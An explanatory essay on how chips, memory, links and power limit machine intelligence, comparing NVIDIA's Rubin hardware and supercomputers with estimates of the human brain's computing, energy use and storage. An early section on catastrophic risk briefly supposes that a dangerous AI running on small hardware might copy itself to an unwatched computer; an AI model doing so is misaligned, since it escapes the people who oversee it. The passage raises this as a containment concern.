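# How computing hardware limits machine intelligence: energy, memory, storage and networks

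## What hardware does machine intelligence run on, and how is it measured?

The computing hardware of an artificial intelligence (AI) system consists of the chips that do its arithmetic, the memory that holds its data, the links that carry data between chips, and the power supply. Leading AI systems run on accelerators, which are chips specialised for doing many multiplications and additions at the same time, and companies install them by the tens of thousands in data centres. Each part of this hardware has a limit. These limits matter to anyone who worries that a very capable AI could cause a catastrophe, because even a cleverly designed AI can compute only as much as its hardware allows. The question is which physical resource runs out first.

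NVIDIA (2026), the largest maker of accelerators, lists several possible limits: arithmetic, communication between chips, delay on the links, the speed and size of memory, and power delivery. It claims that current AI work strains all of them at once. Even if so, a strained resource is not necessarily the one that holds the system back. Janapa Reddi (2026) uses a stricter definition in *MLSYS·IM*. His modelling tool for AI hardware covers 22 constraints, and a constraint *binds* when loosening it would speed up the whole system more than loosening any other.

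Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, has 70 billion learned numbers. At two bytes each, they fill about 140 gigabytes (GB). NVIDIA's H100 accelerator holds 80 GB, so the model does not fit on one chip, however fast the chip's arithmetic is. Splitting the model over two chips provides enough memory, but the chips then have to exchange results, and the speed at which they read their own memory limits how fast the model generates an answer. Doubling the H100's arithmetic speed would therefore barely shorten the user's wait.

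Four things that matter for catastrophic risk depend on which resource is the bottleneck: how many copies of an advanced AI system can run, how fast they think, how fast they improve, and how small a machine can run one. The number of copies is roughly the stock of chips divided by the number of chips each copy occupies. Epoch AI, a research organisation, does a calculation of this kind in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, supposing that all the NVIDIA GB200 and GB300 accelerators in the world at the end of 2025, about 3.4 million, serve a single open model. A system that thinks a hundred times faster than people gets through a week of planning in under two hours, which leaves them less time to notice trouble and stop it. AI systems that take over the design of their successors will still need chip time to run experiments, which limits how fast they can improve.

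The size of the machine also affects how easily people can contain a dangerous system. If the system needs a 100-megawatt site, the authorities can find the site and cut its power. If it runs on a workstation, a thief could carry the workstation off, or the system might copy itself to a computer that nobody is watching.

The relative weight of these worries depends on the kind of superintelligence. A superintelligence is a system that far outperforms the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms in *Superintelligence* (2014). A *speed* superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing group. A *quality* superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly cleverer, somewhat as people are cleverer than chimpanzees.

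The three forms depend on different parts of the hardware. Speed depends on how quickly data reaches the chips' arithmetic units, since a single train of thought proceeds step by step and extra chips shorten each step only up to a point. A collective needs many chips and a lot of memory and electricity, but it can tolerate slower links between its members because they work separately much of the time. The hardware needs of quality are the hardest to specify. Higher quality may require a larger model, which needs more memory and links fast enough for many chips to work as one, or it may require much more computation to build the model. It may also depend more on better algorithms than on any hardware.

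### Operations, joules and bits

The usual unit of work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers that can have a fractional part. Speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. Manufacturers print "FLOPS" for the rate while researchers write "FLOPs" for the count, and Janapa Reddi lists confusing the two among the errors that can ruin a plan for a data centre without anyone noticing. Rates are high enough to need the prefixes tera (10^12), peta (10^15), exa (10^18) and zetta (10^21).

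A joule is a unit of energy, and a watt is a rate of one joule per second. Dividing a chip's FLOP/s by its watts gives FLOP per joule, the standard measure of efficiency. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a single AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, compared with about 20 for a human brain.

A FLOP/s figure means little without the *precision*, the number of bits that represent each number. Scientific simulations often use 64 bits (FP64). Neural networks can tolerate much lower precision, down to 8 bits (FP8) or even 4 (FP4), although a 4-bit number can take only 16 values and needs a scaling factor that it shares with neighbouring numbers. Epoch AI reports that, as a rough rule, halving the precision doubles a chip's throughput. It also halves the memory needed to store the numbers, so Llama 3 70B shrinks from 140 GB at 16 bits to about 35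 GB at 4.

In practice, the speedup from each step down in precision is less even than the rule. NVIDIA rates its current Rubin accelerator at 4 petaFLOP/s in FP16, 17.5 in FP8 and 35 in FP4, but at only 33 teraFLOP/s in FP64, about a thousandth of the FP4 rate. By convention, *exascale* means at least 10^18 operations per second at FP64, but an "exaFLOP" in an advertisement for AI hardware usually refers to lower-precision operations, which are much less demanding. Epoch AI sees little or no room to shrink the formats below 4 bits, so speedups from lower precision cannot continue for long.

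A neural network's *weights*, or parameters, are the numbers it learns during *training*, which adjusts them repeatedly using a large body of data. *Inference* is running the trained model. A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, each about three quarters of an English word. As it runs, it stores intermediate results for the text so far in a working memory called the KV cache.

Two approximations connect these terms to the hardware. Inference takes about 2 FLOP per weight for each token, or 140 billion FLOP per token for Llama 3 70B. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token, because the model has to work out the corrections as well as the answer:

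training FLOP ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

Training a model with 70 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The training time is this number divided by the product of the machine's peak FLOP/s and its *utilisation*, the share of that peak it achieves on the task.

### From the arithmetic unit to the disk

Before a chip can multiply two numbers it has to fetch them, and much of the cost of machine thought lies in the fetching.

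Arithmetic units do the multiplication. On NVIDIA's accelerators, which are graphics processing units (GPUs), these units are called Tensor Cores, and each multiplies whole blocks of numbers at a time. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* reports that the complete silicon of a Rubin GPU has 992 Tensor Cores, some of which NVIDIA disables so that it can still sell chips with small defects.

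The nearest memory is on the chip itself. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* explains that a dedicated circuit locates the required numbers and loads them into a small memory next to the Tensor Cores. Each half of the chip has a larger cache behind that memory. On-chip memory is very fast, but it takes up a lot of silicon for each bit. The Groq 3, a separate NVIDIA chip, relies on it to write tokens with little delay, but each chip holds only roughly 500 MB, and a rack of 256 holds about 128 GB, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* (2026).

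One Rubin GPU has more than twice that much main memory, 288 GB. This is *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips right beside the processor. According to the current specifications, the GPU reads its HBM at 19.2 terabytes per second (TB/s).

Numbers on another GPU have to cross a link. Within a rack they travel over NVLink, NVIDIA's own connection, at 3 TB/s per GPU. Between racks they pass through network cards onto Ethernet or InfiniBand, the two common types of data-centre network, at 0.45 TB/s per GPU. Both figures add together the traffic in the two directions. Flash drives, which are used for storage, are slower still but keep their contents when the power goes off. Storage was once used mainly for training data and saved models. Tom's Hardware describes a newer use, a storage rack that takes in KV cache when long tasks fill up the GPUs' own memory.

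Moving data takes much longer the farther it has to go. A Rubin GPU can read all 288 GB of its HBM in 15 milliseconds. Sending the same data to another GPU in the rack takes about 0.2 seconds at the listed rate, and sending it to another rack takes about 1.3 seconds.

These times depend on *bandwidth*, the amount of data that moves per second. *Latency* is a different quantity, the delay before the first piece of data arrives. To a first approximation,

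transfer time = latency + data ÷ bandwidth

Suppose a link has a latency of one microsecond and carries 1.5 TB/s in one direction. A transfer of 150 GB takes a tenth of a second, so the microsecond is negligible. A message of 1.5 kilobytes takes only a nanosecond to transfer, so practically all of its time is latency, and doubling the bandwidth would save only half a nanosecond. Engineers can usually increase bandwidth by adding wires. Latency is harder to reduce because part of it is the time a signal takes to cover the distance. A system that has to exchange many small messages in sequence incurs that delay with each one.

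### One rack and one site

NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 is a convenient reference point because it is among the most powerful AI machines in production in late 2026 and NVIDIA publishes figures for most of the path just described. The rack contains 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors. NVLink connects the GPUs closely enough for software to treat them as a single accelerator. On its product page, NVIDIA also publishes figures for a 100-megawatt (MW) site with about 40,000 of the same GPUs, or about 555 racks.

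| | One GPU | Rack of 72 GPUs | 100 MW site |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4, inference (sparse) | 50 petaFLOP/s | 3.6 exaFLOP/s | 2 zettaFLOP/s |
| FP4, training (dense) | 35 petaFLOP/s | 2.52 exaFLOP/s | 1.4 zettaFLOP/s |
| FP8, training (dense) | 17.5 petaFLOP/s | 1.26 exaFLOP/s | 0.7 zettaFLOP/s |
| FP64 | 33 teraFLOP/s | 2.4 petaFLOP/s | not given |
| HBM4 capacity | 288 GB | 20.7 TB | 12 PB |
| HBM4 bandwidth | 19.2 TB/s | 1,400 TB/s | 800 PB/s |
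| NVLink bandwidth | 3 TB/s | 216 TB/s | not given |
| Network bandwidth | 0.45 TB/s | 32.4 TB/s | not given |

All of these are the vendor's peak figures, and the top row needs the most caution because a *sparse* rating assumes that the chip can skip part of the work. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Rubin skips values close to zero inside the model. NVIDIA showed benchmark results in which this did not reduce accuracy, but the company selected those results itself. The *dense* rating assumes no skipping and is the safer basis for comparisons.

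Until September 2026, NVIDIA listed 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 3.6 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth per GPU, or 1,580 and 260 TB/s for the rack. TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (2026) reports that the company then lowered the figures on its website without an announcement. Many descriptions of the rack still use the old ones. The HBM4 industry standard provides for about 2 TB/s per stack, so even the reduced memory bandwidth is a fifth above the standard for a GPU with eight stacks. The headline arithmetic rates did not change, so a buyer who looked only at FLOP/s would have missed that the rack's specified speed fell by about 11% for tasks limited by memory bandwidth.

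The site figures involve some rounding. NVIDIA gave 11 petabytes (PB) of HBM4 in its Hot Chips talk and gives 12 PB on its website, while 40,000 GPUs with 288 GB each would have 11.5 PB. A 100 MW site with 40,000 GPUs has 2.5 kilowatts for each GPU and its share of everything else on the site. At the dense FP4 rate, the whole site would do about 1.4 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. The count of 40,000 assumes NVIDIA's own site design, and NVIDIA expects its power management to fit up to 40% more GPUs under a given supply, so an operator who builds differently may get fewer.

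At peak FP8 rates, one rack would finish the training run of 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP in 39 days, and the whole site would finish it in 100 minutes. At 40% utilisation, the rack would need just over three months and the site about four hours. The site probably couldn't finish in four hours, because the links between racks would very likely limit the speed of so short a job split across 40,000 GPUs.

Epoch AI has begun to measure chips for inference by their memory and communication as well as their arithmetic. Its *AI chips* page reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year by this measure, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold.

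## How much computing does a human brain do on 20 watts?

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level thought is possible on that little power, at least in living tissue. This makes the brain the natural yardstick for the hardware of machine intelligence. If chips matched the brain's efficiency, a 100-megawatt site would have enough power for five million human-level minds.

Comparing brains with chips requires a figure for the brain in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), a unit engineers use for chips. Neurons do not perform floating-point operations, so nobody can measure a brain's FLOP/s. Researchers can only estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task that a brain can. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, made such an estimate for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient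 Giving) after consulting more than 30 experts.

He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only known bridge is made of steel. By studying the steel bridge, a builder might work out that 100,000 bricks would do the same job. That would not show that the job needs that many bricks, and it would be odd to say that the steel bridge "is" 100,000 bricks. Similarly, an estimate of brain FLOP/s is an amount of computing that might be enough to match the brain, not the minimum required or a count of the brain's own operations. It also assumes that the right software exists and that the computer has enough memory and bandwidth to keep its arithmetic units busy.

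### Counting spikes and synapses

Carlsmith puts the most weight on the *mechanistic method*, which adds up the computation needed to imitate the brain's parts. A neuron sends a short electrical pulse, or *spike*, down a branching fibre. Each branch ends at a *synapse*, a junction where the spike usually releases chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. In the simplest model, imitating a spike's arrival at a synapse takes one FLOP, which adds the synapse's strength to a running total for the receiving neuron.

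*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), a shorter account of the same work, gives the inputs. The brain has roughly 10^11 neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith thinks an average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. He allows up to 100 FLOP per spike at each synapse, in case synapses do something more complicated than addition.

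(10^14 to 10^15 synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) × (1 to 100 FLOP per spike) = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

Middling values (3 × 10^14 synapses, 0.3 spikes per second, 10 FLOP per spike) give about 10^15.

The model must also compute when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron for this, and the top of that range is enough for a detailed model of the electrical currents through the cell's membrane. For 10^11 neurons, this is again 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, so the total stays at the same order of magnitude. He expects learning to fit in the same range, partly because synapses change more slowly than neurons fire, but he is much less sure of this. He expects the brain's other signals, such as slow chemical messengers and local electric fields, to add little because they are slower, less precise or less common than spikes.

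The estimate depends heavily on the firing rate. In *Brain limits*, Merkle multiplies 10^15 synapses by 10 impulses per second and gets 10^16 synapse operations per second, ten times Carlsmith's highest count.

The brain's energy supply provides a rough check that favours the lower inputs. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) divides the glucose that primate cortex burns by its number of synapses and finds about 7 × 10^-13 micromoles per minute per synapse. Burning a mole of glucose releases about 2.8 million joules, so each synapse accounts for about 3 × 10^-14 watts. At that rate, 10^14 synapses would use about 3 watts, and 10^15 would use about 33, more than the whole brain's 20 watts.

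A similar calculation counts against a rate of 10 spikes per second. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) reports that synaptic transmission for excitatory neurons firing once a second uses about 1.6 billion molecules per second of ATP, which delivers energy inside cells. If that figure is for one neuron, the cortex's roughly 16 billion neurons would need about 4 watts from glucose to fire once a second, and nearly 40 watts to fire ten times a second. Both calculations are crude, since synapses and neurons outside the cortex may use less energy, but they make Merkle's combination of inputs hard to believe.

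### Estimates from vision, heat and communication

Carlsmith's *functional method* starts from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already roughly do, and scales up. The roboticist Hans Moravec applied it to the retina, the neural tissue at the back of the eye. He assumed that the retina's job is to detect edges and motion, and estimated that a computer could do this with 10^9 calculations per second. The brain is a thousand to a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or something else, so the estimate for the whole brain is 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second. Moravec used a factor of about 100,000, which gives 10^14.

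The retina does much more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating the path of moving objects and adapting to changes in light. Neural networks that predict the retina's output need about 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which implies 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain under the same scaling factors. But these networks may use more computation than the retina's task requires, and the retina may not be representative of the brain because it is more specialised and less able to learn than the rest.

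Another estimate starts from the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts pictures into categories, uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture. People recognise about ten images a second, so matching that rate takes 10^10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith then supposes that truly human-level recognition would take a hundred times as much computation, or 10^12 FLOP/s, and that the task uses 1% of the visual cortex, or between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain's neurons. Dividing 10^12 by that share of neurons gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He calls the inputs "very made-up", and with other guesses the range runs from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

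The *limit method* estimates a ceiling from the Landauer limit, the minimum heat that a computer must give off whenever it erases a bit. On 20 watts, a computer could erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If each FLOP erased just one bit, the ceiling would be 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith puts it at about 10^21 FLOP/s for 8-bit numbers and 10^19 for current multiplier designs. The ceiling is not strict, because the brain need not work by FLOP, and a computation can in theory erase very few bits.

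His *communication method* estimates how much arithmetic the brain does from how much signal traffic it carries. AI Impacts, a research group, treated each spike crossing a synapse as one step along a link in a network and counted 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 steps per second. Eight leading supercomputers had a capacity of 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each step per second, and applying that ratio to the brain suggests 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Paul Christiano, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, compared the brain's traffic with that of NVIDIA's V100, an older accelerator, and found that the brain's was no greater. This suggests that the brain does at most the V100's 10^14 FLOP/s. The two results differ by a factor of at least a hundred because they rely on different machines, whose engineers chose different ratios of arithmetic to communication. Carlsmith did not vet either estimate.

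| Estimate in Carlsmith | Starting point | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Spikes, synapses and neurons | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Functional: Moravec's retina | 10^9 calculations per second | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Functional: network models of the retina | 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Functional: visual cortex | 10^10 FLOP/s | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Limit | 20 W and the Landauer limit | ceiling of 10^19 to 7 × 10^21 |
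| Communication: V100 | The chip's own balance | 10^14 or less |
| Communication: supercomputers | 500 to 600 FLOP/s per step | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough for the task, and that the chance of needing more than 10^21 FLOP/s is less than 10%. At 20 watts, 10^15 FLOP/s is 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. These probabilities are the judgment of one person, a philosopher by training, who warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may lean towards low numbers. Still, the mechanistic estimate seems a reasonable place to start, because readers can see what each input stands for and dispute it.

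### Where the 20 watts go

The brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but accounts for 20% of its energy use at rest, and as much as half in early childhood, according to Jamadar and colleagues. Most of this energy use continues whatever the person is doing, and working on a task adds only about 5%, or one watt. Hard thinking also depends on the other 19 watts, which keep the network alive and active.

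In grey matter, which holds the cell bodies and most synapses, about 70% of the energy goes to signalling, including 49% for synaptic transmission. White matter, which consists mostly of long-distance fibres, uses 82% of its energy for upkeep, mainly to maintain the voltage across the fibres' membranes so that they are ready to carry a spike.

Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, divide the energy budget differently. They treat each neuron as an estimator that infers some quantity from noisy signals and expresses the result in the timing of its next spike. According to Vocal's *Brain power*, a reposted commentary on the paper, computation is the ATP a neuron spends on restoring its ion balance after the incoming currents, while communication covers the fibres' resting voltage, the spikes themselves and the recycling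 of the packets that hold transmitter chemicals. A preprint of the paper, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, puts computation in the cortex at 0.1 watts and long-distance communication at 3.5. These figures are for ATP used in the cortex alone, whereas the usual 20 watts is for glucose burned by the whole brain.

The exact ratio of communication energy to computation energy is unreliable. In the first version of *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020), computation used twice as much energy as in the later version, and the ratio was just over 20. The ratio also depends on how the two terms are defined. A synapse both passes on a signal and weights it when it releases its transmitter. Levy and Calvert count the release as communication, but counting it as computation would make the ratio much smaller.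 Even if the ratio were several times smaller, communication would still use more energy than computation. Chips also spend much of their energy moving data.

### Could the brain be doing far more, or far less?

If sending a signal takes so much energy, evolution should have favored neurons that do as much processing as possible before they send one. Dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs, could do some of this processing. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* proposes that adding such active branches to artificial networks would reduce the energy they use for communication. If real dendrites compute a lot, counting one addition per spike underestimates how much computing the brain does.

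It is hard to tell how much this estimate understates the computing needed. Beniaguev and colleagues trained a deep neural network in 2020 to imitate a single cortical neuron, and Carlsmith notes that using such a network for every neuron could bring the total to about 10^21 FLOP/s. That figure reflects only one way of imitating a neuron, and a smaller network or an undiscovered formula might reproduce the same behaviour with much less computing.

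Rasumov and De Schutter (2015), in *ATP consumption in molecular signaling of CA1 Hippocampus neurons*, claim that most of a neuron's computing happens in chemical reactions before any spike leaves the cell. Carlsmith replies to such arguments that a process inside a cell matters to the brain's performance only if it changes the signals the cell sends to others, so a model that reproduces those signals can leave out the rest. This seems correct, but reproducing the signals could still take a lot of computation, since a single spike could depend on a great deal of chemistry.

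The most extreme claims are hard to reconcile with the brain's energy budget. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* repeats a speculative estimate that protein fibres in a neuron perform 10^13 operations per second, compared with about 10^3 for the neuron's ordinary electrical activity. If every neuron worked at the higher rate, the brain would perform 10^24 operations per second, over a hundred times the number of bits that 20 watts could erase in that time. Nearly all of those operations would therefore have to erase nothing, and no known evidence requires the brain to work this way.

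The level of detail chosen can change the answer far more than any measured input. *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, estimates the computing needed to copy a particular brain at successive levels of detail. The estimates are about 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of whole groups of neurons, 10^18 for a network of spiking neurons, 10^22 for the electrical behaviour of each cell's parts, 10^25 once the model includes the cell's chemistry, and 10^43 for the random motion of single molecules. Even the spiking network needs more computing than Carlsmith's highest mechanistic figure. One way to reach 10^18 is to update each of 10^15 synapses a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike has arrived, while Carlsmith counts only the computing triggered by spikes.

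Neuroscientists do not yet know which level of detail is the right one. *Quantifying Resource Use in Computations* (2009) points out that the basic computing unit could be the cell, the synapse or even the single receptor. But AI developers do not need to copy anyone's brain, so the more detailed levels matter for AI only if the brain's abilities depend on that detail.

The 10^15 figure may also be too high. Evolution had to build the brain from slow parts, fit it into a skull and grow it from a genome, without ever starting over, so a better design might need less computation to do the same work. Carlsmith adds that methods like his overestimate when applied to ordinary computers. Simulating a processor wire by wire would take many operations for each one the processor performs.

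Another common argument for a lower figure is that neurons are noisy and the brain keeps many near-duplicates. Zheng and Meister (2024) dispute this in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. A single fibre of the optic nerve can time its signal to within a millisecond, and in the primate retina just one neuron of each type covers each point of the visual field, with little overlap. Their evidence comes mostly from the senses, though, and they admit that nobody has a good explanation for why the parts of the brain that plan and decide need so many neurons. Carlsmith finds the case for a lower figure stronger than the case for a higher one, and the energy calculations also suggest a lower figure.

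### Ten bits per second

The puzzle about the planning and deciding parts of the brain comes from Zheng and Meister's main claim that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. They count how many different actions would have been possible in a given time, ignoring variations that don't affect the task.

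A skilled typist writes 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. To check whether finger speed limits this rate, Zheng and Meister looked at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, and one record holder memorised his in 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. The record for memorising a shuffled pack of cards is about 18 bits per second. Their survey also includes higher rates, such as 28 to 45 for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects, so 10 bits per second is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

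Zheng and Meister estimate that the six million colour-sensing cells of one eye can transmit 1.6 billion bits per second, over a hundred million times the rate at which the person uses information.

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected that the estimate of ten bits per second left out the unconscious signals that let people stand, walk and recover from a trip. He told Zimmer (2024) of *The New York Times* that including them would make the rate vastly higher, although he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, calculates that describing a body's posture takes 465 bits per second, based on 14 groups of joints with ten positions each, sampled ten times a second. That figure would be right only if every position were equally likely and independent of the others. They aren't, so the true rate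 is lower, just as the predictability of English reduces the information in each keystroke, but it may well exceed ten bits per second.

Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that the measure counts a person's choice of which way to turn a face of the cube, but not the work of gripping, balancing and correcting. All the measurements also come from people acting through an ordinary body, so they might miss a faster stream of plans or ideas inside the head. Jiang regards the size of any such stream as an open empirical question. The answer matters for proposals to help people keep up with AI. Elon Musk has said that the purpose of his implant company, Neuralink, is to create a high-bandwidth link between brains and AI. Zheng and Meister predict that such a link would carry about 10 bits per second, no more than a telephone call.

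A low output rate does not limit how much computing the brain can do. At 10^15 FLOP/s and 10 bits per second, the brain would use 10^14 FLOP for each bit of behaviour. A chess program similarly searches millions of positions to produce one move. The low rate does limit how much of a fast AI's work a human supervisor could follow.

### How much a brain stores

Most neuroscientists think that memories lie mainly in the strengths of synapses, so the brain's memory capacity is roughly the number of synapses times the bits each can hold. Bartol and colleagues estimated the bits per synapse in 2015 by reconstructing a piece of rat hippocampus from electron-microscope images. They compared pairs of synapses joining the same two cells at the same branch. Both synapses in such a pair have had the same history of signals, so any difference in size shows how imprecisely the brain sets a synapse. The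 differences were small enough to allow about 26 distinguishable sizes, or 4.7 bits.

Zheng and Meister round this to 5 bits, multiply by 10^14 synapses and get about 50 terabytes. They consider this a vast overestimate, since it assumes that every combination of synapse strengths would make a working brain. The estimate also uses a synapse's size as a proxy for its strength and extrapolates from a rat sample to the whole human brain.

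They then estimate how much information ever gets into the brain. The genome holds at most 0.8 gigabytes, and a person who took in 10 bits per second day and night for 100 years would gather just under 4 gigabytes more. The total, under 5 gigabytes, is about a ten-thousandth of the capacity.

This second bound is weaker than it looks because it depends on the figure of 10 bits per second, which covers only what people can act on or report. Zheng and Meister answer that unconscious learning adds very little. Their example is kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose brains needed to absorb only about two bits about which angles are common. But the angles of stripes are about the simplest regularity a visual system could learn, so the example is little evidence of how much people learn unconsciously about faces, voices or the way objects fall.

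The information that goes into a system can also be much smaller than the memory it needs to work fast. A program of a few lines can fill a large table of results, and a computer that has to look those results up instantly must hold the whole table. So the 5 gigabytes do not show that a human-level AI would fit on a memory stick. And the 50 terabytes are not a minimum if the brain stores information as wastefully as Zheng and Meister suppose.

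### The computing in a lifetime of learning

An adult brain is the product of decades of training, and a fair comparison with AI has to include them. The usual estimate multiplies Carlsmith's rate by a billion seconds, which is about 32 years:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP

A brain learns while it runs, and the estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second is meant to cover learning, so there is no separate training computation to add as there is for a neural network. Over a billion seconds, the mechanistic range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second gives a total of 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. The brain uses 2 × 10^10 joules in that time, or about 5,600 kilowatt-hours.

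Using 10^24 FLOP as an estimate of the computing needed to train a human-level AI is risky, because it assumes that the AI would learn as much from each operation as a child does. Some systems have needed far more practice than people. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games of Go against itself in training, while a person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000.

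The sum also leaves out evolution. A newborn brain comes with a body plan, drives and rules for learning that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Ajeya Cotra, then Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, estimated in 2020 that all the nervous systems in that history performed about 10^41 FLOP in total. If AI developers had to repeat that computation, no foreseeable hardware would be enough.

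The small size of the genome suggests that engineers need not repeat all of evolution's computation. Each child inherits at most 0.8 gigabytes of the result, far too little to specify the strength of every synapse, so people must inherit mostly a compact design for a learner. Evolution may have used 10^41 FLOP to find such a design by blind search, but engineers can search deliberately and examine a working example. How much of the search they can skip is unknown. The figure of 10^24 FLOP covers only one lifetime's learning by someone who already has the design.

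## How do supercomputers and AI data centres compare with the brain?

LineShine, the fastest supercomputer in the public rankings, does about 2,200 times the 10^15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match a human brain. It draws two million times the brain's power, so by this measure the brain does about a thousand times as much computing per joule. But the rankings measure a kind of arithmetic that neural networks do not need. With the arithmetic that AI uses, the brain's lead in efficiency shrinks to a small factor and may disappear. Its lead in access to memory is much larger.

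The TOP500 project (2026), which has ranked supercomputers since 1993, measures each machine's speed on High Performance Linpack (HPL), a benchmark that solves a huge system of linear equations at FP64 precision. Its companion list, the Green500, ranks the same machines by FLOP per joule. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* reports that neither list's top ten changed between June and November 2026. The last column below gives speeds on a second benchmark, HPCG, which tests less regular computation.

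| Machine | HPL speed (FP64) | Power | FLOP per joule | HPCG speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine, China | 2.198 exaFLOP/s | 42.2 MW | 5.2 × 10^10 | 22.0 petaFLOP/s |
| El Capitan, US | 1.809 exaFLOP/s | 29.7 MW | 6.1 × 10^10 | 17.4 petaFLOP/s |
| Frontier, US | 1.353 exaFLOP/s | 24.6 MW | 5.5 × 10^10 | 14.1 petaFLOP/s |
| Aurora, US | 1.012 exaFLOP/s | 38.7 MW | 2.6 × 10^10 | 5.6 petaFLOP/s |
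| JUPITER Booster, Germany | 1.000 exaFLOP/s | 15.8 MW | 6.3 × 10^10 | none submitted by June |
| Fugaku, Japan | 0.442 exaFLOP/s | 29.9 MW | 1.5 × 10^10 | 16.0 petaFLOP/s |
| KAIROS, France | 0.003 exaFLOP/s | 0.046 MW | 7.3 × 10^10 | not in the top ten |

KAIROS leads the Green500 with 73.3 gigaFLOP/s per watt. Its small size helps, because efficiency tends to fall slightly as a given design grows. These figures are imprecise. In the June table from TOP500 (2026), dividing KAIROS's listed speed by its listed power gives only 66 gigaFLOP/s per watt, so the two numbers probably come from different runs.

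### An exaflop on 20 watts?

A popular comparison assumes that the brain performs an exaflop (10^18 FLOP/s) on 20 watts while a supercomputer needs 20 megawatts to do the same, which would make the brain a million times as efficient. The supercomputer figure is about right, as JUPITER shows. The brain figure is a thousand times Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s and ten times the top of his mechanistic range. Using his central estimate, the brain would be about a thousand times as efficient as the supercomputer.

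Differences in precision account for most of the remaining gap. An FP64 number carries about 16 decimal digits, and simulations of weather or explosions need them because rounding errors build up over millions of steps. Neural networks do not need that much precision, and the brain does not seem to either, since its synapses store under five bits each.

Ranked supercomputers run much faster when a task allows lower-precision arithmetic. The HPL-MxP benchmark solves the same kind of equations as the ranking benchmark but does much of the arithmetic at lower precision. According to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), El Capitan reaches 16.7 exaFLOP/s on HPL-MxP, 9.2 times its FP64 speed. LineShine speeds up only 3.6-fold because it has no accelerators. CHIE-4, a SoftBank machine built from NVIDIA's AI chips, speeds up 24.4-fold.

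NVIDIA's Rubin chip goes further in the same direction. At FP64, the 40,000 GPUs of the 100 MW reference site would do about 1.3 exaFLOP/s, roughly as much as Frontier but with four times the power, so the site would be a poor use of electricity for conventional physics. NVIDIA rates the same site at 1,400 exaFLOP/s at FP4.

The next table shows the brain's FLOP per joule divided by the machine's, for the low end, middle and high end of Carlsmith's mechanistic range. A value below 1 means the machine is more energy-efficient. These ratios are calculated from vendors' ratings, one benchmark and one estimate for the brain, and nobody has measured them.

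| Machine and precision | FLOP per joule | Brain at 10^13 FLOP/s | Brain at 10^15 FLOP/s | Brain at 10^17 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine, FP64 | 5.2 × 10^10 | 10 | 960 | 96,000 |
| AI site, FP64 | 1.3 × 10^10 | 38 | 3,800 | 380,000 |
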